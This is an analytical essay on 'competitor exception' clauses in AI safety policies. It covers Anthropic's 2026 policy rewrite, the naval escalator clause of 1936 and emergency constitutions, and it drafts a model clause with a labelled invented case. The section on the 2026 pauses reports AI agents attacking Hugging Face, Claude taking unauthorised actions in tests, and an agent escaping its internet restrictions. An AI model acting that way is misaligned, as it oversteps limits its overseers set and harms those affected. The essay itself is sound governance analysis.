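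A policy revision soon after a rival's release is weaker evidence of an undeclared exception than it seems. If rivals make 12 important releases a year at random times, there is about a 63% chance that at least one falls in the 30 days before any given revision. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, so about five of those revisions would follow a rival's release that closely by chance alone. A revision is much more suspicious if it comes just before the company's own model would have failed the old rule.

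Anthropic already makes this kind of checking easier for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of goals it has completed or substantially changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic reported meeting the goal in October, almost three months early, and readers can compare its account with the original wording. Anthropic could also preserve the original wording of every threshold and duty in the policy.

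### What Anthropic gave up in February 2026

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy is the clearest case of a developer changing its rules because of rivals. Anthropic dropped its duty to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time, a duty that Williams and Freund trace to the first version of the policy. It now says it cannot commit to meeting its industry-wide recommendations by itself.

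The immediate loss of protection was smaller than this suggests. Anthropic promised to keep its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. It had never fully defined the levels above ASL-3, so the old policy committed it to wait for safeguards that it mostly hadn't specified yet. Anthropic gave up a duty to stop later, when stopping might be expensive.

The rewrite also removed the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for automated AI research, which concerned fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's models were approaching this threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. The nearest equivalent in the current policy is the much more demanding threshold for a "highly capable" model.

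This looks suspicious, but Anthropic probably didn't rewrite the policy to escape the particular duty that came with crossing the old threshold. It would only have had to write an argument identifying the main risks from a misaligned model and explaining how it had reduced them. It had already promised similar reports for its new frontier models, and published one for Opus 4.6 that same day. Its Risk Reports now cover much of the same material.

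### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons besides the general argument about collective action. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

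The second was that the US government had done little about AI safety. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. Anthropic could have defined those levels so that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would betray the purpose of the policy.

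Uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is a weak reason to drop a duty to stop. When Anthropic was unsure, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and by its own account the burden was reasonable. Slow government action is a good reason to stop expecting a company's promises to become law, but less clearly a reason for the company to withdraw them. The third reason is stronger, because if no company can build a safeguard alone, a promise to wait for it could mean stopping indefinitely.

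Even then, Anthropic would need the argument about rivals to explain why it shouldn't stop indefinitely, and that argument rested on a forecast. The announcement named no rival that had passed a threshold without adequate protections. Anthropic reported that the one time it raised its safeguards to a higher level on its own, the change was manageable.

### Karnofsky's defence and the charge of a broken promise

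Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that the original plan did not depend on commitments being "ironclad". A safeguard that companies widely adopted or publicly supported could influence policy even if any of them could later abandon it. Voluntary practices could become the minimum for regulation if political will turned out to be strong, and might be the best anyone could get if it turned out to be weak.

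Karnofsky also suggested in earlier writing that voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful developer was close to building more capable models. He says he always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. He isn't neutral, since he is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, but his earlier support for escape clauses shows that he didn't invent this position to defend the rewrite.

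Critics reply that others had understood the commitment differently. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some critics recall Anthropic employees repeatedly telling them that the policy was binding on the company. Karnofsky has answered that he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who relied on it.

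Anthropic seems not to have broken the policy's rules, because it had always said that it would revise the policy and it made this revision openly. Since October 2024, a footnote had also made the duty to stop conditional on what rivals did, so anyone who still thought the duty was absolute had missed the exception. But Anthropic's summary of that version left the footnote out, so people who relied on the summary were not being careless.

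Karnofsky's defence also gives readers a reason to doubt other safety frameworks. If they should have known that a company might abandon its central duty once the politics changed, they should also discount the duties that remain, including Anthropic's promise to maintain its biological safeguards whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund reasonably argue that an honest revision is better than a promise the company won't keep, but a revision doesn't restore the old promise's value to the people who relied on it.

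### Is amending a rule different from making an exception?

If Anthropic had kept its old policy in February 2026 and invoked the footnote, it would have had to identify a particular reckless developer and keep the promises attached to the footnote. The ordinary duty would still have applied to its next model unless it invoked the footnote again.

Anthropic amended the policy, so it did not have to show any of this about a particular rival. The change covers every danger at once and has no end date. The same evidence would not have satisfied OpenAI's section 4.3 either, because Anthropic was acting on a forecast.

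An amendment does have some procedural advantages over an exception. Anthropic explained its change at length and made it before the most expensive duties applied, so critics could object and employees could decide whether to stay before a dangerous new model was waiting for release. An amendment also needs the board's approval, whereas executives might invoke an exception themselves within a few days. Companies also need to be able to amend their rules to fix bad ones.

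Those differences are procedural. In both cases, the company owes less than before because of what other developers do or might do, and it benefits from its own judgment about them. A useful test is whether the company would have made the same change without rivals. Anthropic might well have narrowed its list of insiders anyway, since its reasons concerned jailbreaks and theft. It probably wouldn't have dropped the duty to stop, because it argued that others would carry on. Williams and Freund also treat the collective action problem as the main justification for dropping that duty.

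The February rewrite was therefore in substance a competitor exception, and a broader one than either company's clauses had allowed. Anthropic may have been right to make it, but should still have to answer the questions a declared exception would raise, such as what it knows about its rivals and how far its protections can fall.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

After giving up its duty to stop, Anthropic stopped several times anyway, and so did OpenAI.

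Anthropic was already holding back its Mythos model when it rewrote the policy. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dario Amodei's statement that the company held the model back for four months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, dates the hold from February to June and quotes his estimate that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting. If Anthropic really was several months ahead, it was waiting when it is easiest for a developer to wait.

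Both companies had trouble with their own systems in the summer. OpenAI paused part of its training in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic paused some of its own after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests in which Anthropic had deliberately turned off the model's usual cyber safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. Product teams stopped developing new features. But Axios observed that neither company was stopping altogether.

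Employees may have influenced these decisions. More than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called OpenAI's pause a positive sign. She thinks slowing down should mean taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not waiting for a fixed period.

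OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Two days after that decision became public, Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, but restricted access at first.

Anthropic's delay in November was different because it did not follow an incident. Amodei said that Anthropic had raised the standards it must meet before training its next generation of models, and had no credible concern that an incident had occurred. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000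 security problems in its internal systems, which suggests that the extra time was useful.

The hold on releases is harder to assess. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports Amodei's statement that the setbacks had caused "costly delays", but also notes that Anthropic had updated its top models in recent months. Tech Trenches dates the latest update to 9 November, three weeks before the announcement. Anthropic seems to have held back some newer models until their misuse filters improved, while it kept selling others.

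### How much the delays cost

The delay is difficult to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for starting pre-training or will see the new one. The best evidence that the delay was real may be the company's share prospectus, which in October already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. METR's team inside Anthropic could perhaps check the dates, but METR is not known to have published any confirmation.

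The rise in Anthropic's share price on the day of the announcement is even weaker evidence of the delay's cost than it first seems. According to Tech Trenches, the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy the shares regardless of the delay.

Delaying pre-training is probably a bigger competitive sacrifice than delaying a release by the same amount of time. While Anthropic holds back a finished model, it loses sales but may still use the model for its own research. If it delays pre-training, it gets the next model later. But six weeks is only about 12% to 23% of the six- to twelve-month lead that Amodei thinks American companies usually have over Chinese ones. He says in his November essay that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That is a reason against a very long delay, but only a weak reason against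 a six-week one.

The pauses are also imperfect evidence of whether a developer would stop alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in late summer, when they were under public scrutiny and had endorsed the same employee letter. Each therefore had less reason to fear that the other would race ahead. Anthropic's November delay is better evidence, because it was voluntary and no incident forced it. However, OpenAI, one of Anthropic's closest rivals, was not moving at full speed either, as it was still holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

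### Why the pauses do not test the clauses

OpenAI's exception covers lowering safeguards because of a rival, but in 2026 OpenAI stopped because its own agents had escaped their limits. A company that responds responsibly to an embarrassing failure of its own can still weaken a filter when its model is working well and customers are leaving for a less restricted competitor.

None of the reasons Anthropic gave for its delays matches the conditions in its appendix either. It did not claim that it had a clear lead or that all its competitors were careful. It used its freedom to pause, which it has under any version of the policy, and it can resume when it likes. Tech Trenches had mocked an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did, arguing that one of them never would. Tech Trenches concedes that the November delay does not depend on rivals, but objects that Anthropic alone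 decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own. If he meant that it would never delay anything unilaterally, he was partly wrong, but a six-week delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a year's delay were needed.

The closest thing to a real test came in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. Anyone could remove the model's safeguards, and it was competitive with leading American models at coding, so an OpenAI executive who wanted to invoke section 4.3 in cybersecurity had a plausible reason. OpenAI is not known to have tried, and in September it said that Astra needed stronger safeguards. But the government tests had left unclear whether Kimi K3 reached High capability, and OpenAI could keep its safeguards without losing much because Astra was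 far more capable than anything Moonshot offered. OpenAI would face a harder test if a rival with an equally good model and weak filters were taking a growing share of its customers.

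## Drafting a clause that is harder to abuse

OpenAI gave up little by keeping its safeguards after Kimi K3. A competitor clause also has to work when keeping safeguards means giving up a lot and the people interpreting the clause want it to permit more than it does. People who draft treaties and constitutions have faced this problem for much longer than AI companies.

### The naval escalator clause

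In March 1936 the United States, Britain and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty. Japan, the other great naval power in the Pacific, did not. The text, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, capped new battleships at 35,000 tons and their guns at 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of a 1922 naval treaty failed to agree to the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937.

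The condition on the 14-inch gun limit was easy to apply because nobody had to judge another country's intentions or search its shipyards. The deadline passed without general agreement, as the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* records, so the limit never took effect.

Article 25, known as the escalator clause, was much harder to apply. If a country outside the treaty had authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, each party could exceed them as far as it considered necessary for its national security. But it first had to tell the others precisely what it proposed and why, and consult them on keeping the departure small. Three months after the first notice, every party could depart from the limits until the treaty expired at the end of 1942, unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

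In January 1938 the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons, according to NavWeaps. The three governments asked Japan for information and assurances on 5 February. A week later Japan refused both requests and would not discuss future limits, as Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, told Parliament (Hansard, 1938).

The governments still had no proof. Cordell Hull, the American secretary of state, admitted privately that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship over the limits, in a telegram that President Roosevelt approved (Hull, 1938, *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*). Johnson reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the French had not been able to establish the facts with certainty either.

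Hull got around this by changing what counted as evidence. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed telling the other parties that Japan's refusal left them no alternative but to accept the reports. Britain used very similar wording when it and the United States gave notice at the start of April, according to *Naval Force*, a New Zealand newspaper report from the time, available on Papers Past. France said it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded the limit.

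The consultation that followed did some good. The United States wanted no new upper limit, but Kennedy reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* that the British insisted any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none, and that the French also wanted a ceiling. On 30 June the three governments settled on 45,000 tons, about 29% higher than before, and left the limit on guns at 16 inches. Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure and would stay at 40,000 tons for now (Hansard).

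The suspicions about Japan were correct, but the estimates were far too low. Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato in November 1937 and its sister ship Musashi in late March 1938, just before the notices went out. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *"Operation Heaven Number One" (Ten-ichi-go)* lists their displacement as 65,000 tons and their guns as 18.1 inches. American naval intelligence still estimated 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns in October 1942, and its estimates became fairly accurate only in 1944 and 1945.

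A rival's silence is weak evidence on its own. In 1938, attachés' reports pointed to the same conclusion as Japan's silence, and Japan had another reason to say nothing, since Japanese naval circles claimed that a country with a weaker navy had to keep its plans secret. AI companies also have innocent reasons for secrecy, and Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about filters it did use. A drafter should therefore treat a rival's refusal to answer as a reason to test its model, which is much easier than measuring a battleship in a closed shipyard.

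Article 25 had two other weaknesses that an AI company could copy by accident. The right to depart would have lasted for the rest of the treaty's term even if Japan had scrapped its ships the next month. The clause also applied no matter who had provoked whom. Japanese naval circles said in April that they would have to build bigger ships if the treaty powers went above 35,000 tons, although Yamato was already under construction.

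The comparison with AI companies fails because the naval clause had a defensive purpose that competitor clauses usually lack. A larger battleship could fight another large battleship, but weakening OpenAI's filters mostly doesn't protect people from a rival's weak filters. A competitor clause should therefore be harder to use. OpenAI also has no treaty partners that it must consult and that might insist on a ceiling. The treaty's drafters wrote that none of its provisions should be a precedent for any future treaty.

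### Separating the declaration from the power

Constitutions deal with a similar conflict of interest when they let somebody declare an emergency. In the Roman Republic, either of the two consuls, who were the chief magistrates, could name a dictator, usually on the Senate's advice. The dictator had exceptional authority for up to six months to deal with a particular crisis. By custom a consul didn't name himself, so whoever decided that Rome needed a dictator didn't get the power.

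This worked for a long time, but it depended on the consul being free to choose. Sulla became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC, after winning a civil war, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. In both cases someone else still made the appointment formally, but no longer had much choice. OpenAI has a milder version of this problem, since its leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group that is supposed to advise it.

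Bruce Ackerman (2004), a constitutional lawyer at Yale, proposed a similar separation for modern democracies after a major terrorist attack. Under the plan in *The Emergency Constitution*, the executive could act alone for only a week or two. Emergency powers would then lapse unless a majority of the legislature voted to continue them. Each further extension of about two months would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. At that last stage, slightly more than a fifth of the legislators could end the emergency.

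The most serious criticism is that a well-designed emergency procedure can make emergencies seem normal. *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) objects to protecting the ordinary constitution by setting it aside in a crisis. It notes that Ackerman asks readers to assume that attacks like September 11 will recur often, in which case a country could spend much of its time under the exception. An AI company could too, since it seems likely to always have some careless rival. A respectable procedure would then make its weak safeguards look like responsible policy.

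Rising majorities also work less well on a company's board than in a legislature. On a board of seven, a simple majority is four votes, 60% and 70% both require five, and 80% requires six. More importantly, directors generally want the company to succeed and the public can't vote them out, whereas a legislature has an opposition that wants the government to fail, and voters who live with the danger can remove its members. In the Roman and American examples, the government is also supposed to use its power against the threat, while a company that weakens its filters mainly gets a less restricted product.

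Still, the parts of these precedents that required someone else to act seem worth copying, as does the default that the exception ends unless somebody can justify it again.

### What the firm may relax, and when

The condition on guns in the 1936 treaty shows how much trouble a specific, checkable trigger can save. A competitor clause could require the firm to identify a released model, the dangerous tasks it performs, and the tests that its safeguards fail. The firm then couldn't rely on a forecast, an unreleased system or a general feeling that rivals are reckless. This trigger would miss some real dangers. For example, a firm may be right that a rival is running a badly monitored model internally but be unable to prove it. That seems acceptable, because the firm would lose only its permission to weaken its own safety commitments.

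OpenAI's floor falls when the rival's safeguards weaken. A fixed floor, such as stopping at least 80% of a standard set of attacks, would limit how far firms can lower their safeguards in response to each other. But attackers invent new methods, and a developer can tune its filters to attacks it has already seen, so someone has to keep updating the set without changing the percentage. The floor can also become the target. If a firm stops 97% of attacks today and writes 80% into its policy, its product teams know they can let that rate fall by 17 percentage points and still comply.

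The clause could be limited to one capability area at a time, as OpenAI's already is, so that a rival's failings in one area don't excuse weaker safeguards in another. But some protections cover several areas. Account checks, monitoring and security for the model's weights help against both hackers and people trying to make a pathogen. A drafter would have to exclude these shared protections from the clause, which could force the firm to build separate filters that it would rather combine. AI self-improvement should probably be excluded too, because substitution hardly applies to loss of control.

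### What the firm must say first

The clause should require a firm to announce a change before making it, so that employees, evaluators and officials have time to find a mistake while the old safeguard is still working. The parties to the naval treaty had to wait three months, and Hull warned that the United States might act alone if even the preliminary talks dragged on. A rival's weak filters might not last three months, so 30 days' notice may be enough for an AI model. Attackers could also learn from the notice when a filter will get weaker, so the public version should describe the kind of protection and the size of the change, while the evaluator gets the technical details.

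**Written reasons.** If executives have to write down their case before the decision, they can't easily replace a commercial reason with a better-sounding one afterwards. The document should name the rival's model and include the unfavourable test results and objections that directors need to see. Written reasons take time to prepare, and the firm can face legal penalties if a public statement turns out to be misleading, so lawyers may make the document too vague to be informative. A fixed list of questions with numerical answers would help, though a firm could still choose flattering tests.

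### How the exception ends

**An expiry date** forces the people who want the exception to make their case again with new evidence. Without one, the firm can keep its weaker safeguard by doing nothing, as the naval powers could until 1942. Renewals may still become routine, especially if customers have started to depend on the less restricted product. Ackerman's rising majorities could help here, even on a small committee. If it has five members, the first approval could need three votes, the first renewal four and any later renewal all five.

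The clause can require the firm to keep the old safeguard in working order and restore it automatically, without a new decision, either on the expiry date or soon after the rival repairs its own. Otherwise the expiry date may be of little use, because engineers may have removed the safeguard or the firm may say it needs six months to build a replacement. The requirement costs money, since the firm has to maintain a safeguard it isn't using, and customers may lose a feature with a week's warning. It also rules out changes the firm can't reverse, such as publishing a model's weights.

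**A firm should not benefit from a race it provoked.** Suppose a firm weakens its filters, a rival copies it, and the firm then cites the rival to weaken them further. The firm could describe the rival's conduct truthfully in each request. The clause could bar the firm from citing releases it provoked, but it is hard to prove why a competitor acted, so a ban that required such proof would hardly ever apply. A broader ban would leave no exception at all, because almost any frontier release probably makes other developers hurry. A fixed period would be easier to administer. The clause could bar the firm from citing any release made within 180 days after the firm lowered its own safeguards in the same area. This rule is cruder, because some of those releases will have had nothing to do with the firm.

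### An illustrative model clause

No company has adopted the following clause. It is an illustration, and its numbers are placeholders that would need testing.

1. **Trigger.** The company may lower a safeguard because of another developer only if an outside evaluator, chosen by the board, confirms two facts. The developer has released a model at least as capable as the company's at the dangerous tasks in question, and its safeguards fall below the floor in paragraph 3. A refusal to disclose information does not confirm either fact.
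2. **Scope.** The change may affect only that capability area. It may not affect AI self-improvement, security for model weights or protections that other areas share, and the company must be able to reverse it.
3. **Floor.** The company's safeguards must still stop at least 80% of the evaluator's current set of attacks. They must also keep blocking help that the other developer's model does not already give.
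4. **Notice and reasons.** At least 30 days before the change, the company publishes what it will lower and why. The evaluator and the board's safety committee receive every test result and staff objection.
5. **Decision.** The five-member committee decides, with no executives voting. Approval needs three votes, a first renewal four, and later renewals five.
6. **End.** Approval lasts 60 days. The old safeguard returns when approval expires, or within seven days after the evaluator finds that the other developer has repaired its own.
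7. **Provocation.** The company may not rely on a release that came within 180 days after it lowered its own safeguards in that area, even under this clause.
8. **No other route.** The company follows the same procedure if it wants to amend a safety rule, or judge a weaker safeguard sufficient, because of another developer's conduct.

The clause includes paragraph 8 because OpenAI can count rivals' models under section 4.2 without using its competitor exception, and because Anthropic got a broader result by amending its policy. A legislature could give the committee's vote to a regulator and leave the other paragraphs nearly unchanged.

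### An invented case

The companies, dates and results in this case are also invented, to illustrate how the clause would work.

On 1 March 2027 a developer called Birch starts selling a model with hardly any cyber filters. A competitor, Alder, has a similar model with much stronger filters. On 8 March Alder's product team asks to stop blocking two kinds of request. The first is for a working attack on a known flaw that the software's maker has already fixed. Network defenders use such attacks to check their own systems. The second is to search other people's software for undiscovered flaws.

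The team attaches three news stories about Birch, all based on the same tester's work. It also suggests relaxing Alder's biology filters, reasoning that if Birch is this careless about hacking, it is probably careless about pathogens too. Alder's chief executive drops that suggestion because the team has no evidence about Birch's biology safeguards, then sends the rest to the evaluator.

The evaluator reports on 24 March. On tasks that ask for attacks on known flaws, Birch's model succeeds 61% of the time and Alder's, with its filters off, 58%. Birch's safeguards stop 12% of 500 misuse attempts, and Alder's stop 97%. These results confirm the trigger for known flaws.

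The result is different for unknown flaws, where Alder's model finds 19 of the 50 that the evaluator planted in test software and Birch's finds two. An attacker turned away by Alder couldn't get the same help from Birch, so this part of the request fails under paragraph 1 and would fail even if Birch had no filters.

The request about known flaws also needs to be narrowed. If Alder removed the filter entirely, its safeguards would stop only 320 of the 500 attempts, or 64%, which is below the floor. The team proposes allowing help only with flaws that the software's maker fixed more than 90 days ago, in which case the safeguards would stop 430 attempts, or 86%. The evaluator tests Birch's model on the 55 attempts that Alder would newly let through, and it helps with 52. Alder has to keep blocking the other three, so its final figure is 433, or about 87%.

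Alder publishes its notice on 25 March. During the next month, an employee objects that criminals would gain a second supplier and could run more attacks, even if each one was already possible with Birch's model. The evaluator's tests had missed this because they measured what the models could do, not how often people would use them. The committee adds a daily limit for each account and approves the change on 26 April by four votes to one.

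The weaker filter starts on 27 April, eight weeks after Birch's release, and the approval runs until 26 June. During those eight weeks, Alder has lost some sales and some defenders have had to wait. If Birch had added good filters in that time, Alder's request would have failed.

Birch adds them on 1 June. The evaluator confirms on 9 June that they work, and Alder has to restore its old filter by 16 June, ten days before the approval would have expired. Several customers complain, but Alder's executives can't use the complaints to keep the weaker filter, because restoring the old one doesn't require a vote.

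On 20 July a third developer, Cedar, releases a capable model with weak cyber filters, and Alder's product team wants to try again. Cedar's release came 84 days after Alder lowered its safeguards, so paragraph 7 bars the request. Cedar may never have noticed what Alder did, and if so, the refusal is unfair to Alder and unhelpful to the defenders who liked the tool. Alder can still offer the tool to defenders it has vetted if it keeps the filter in place for everyone else.
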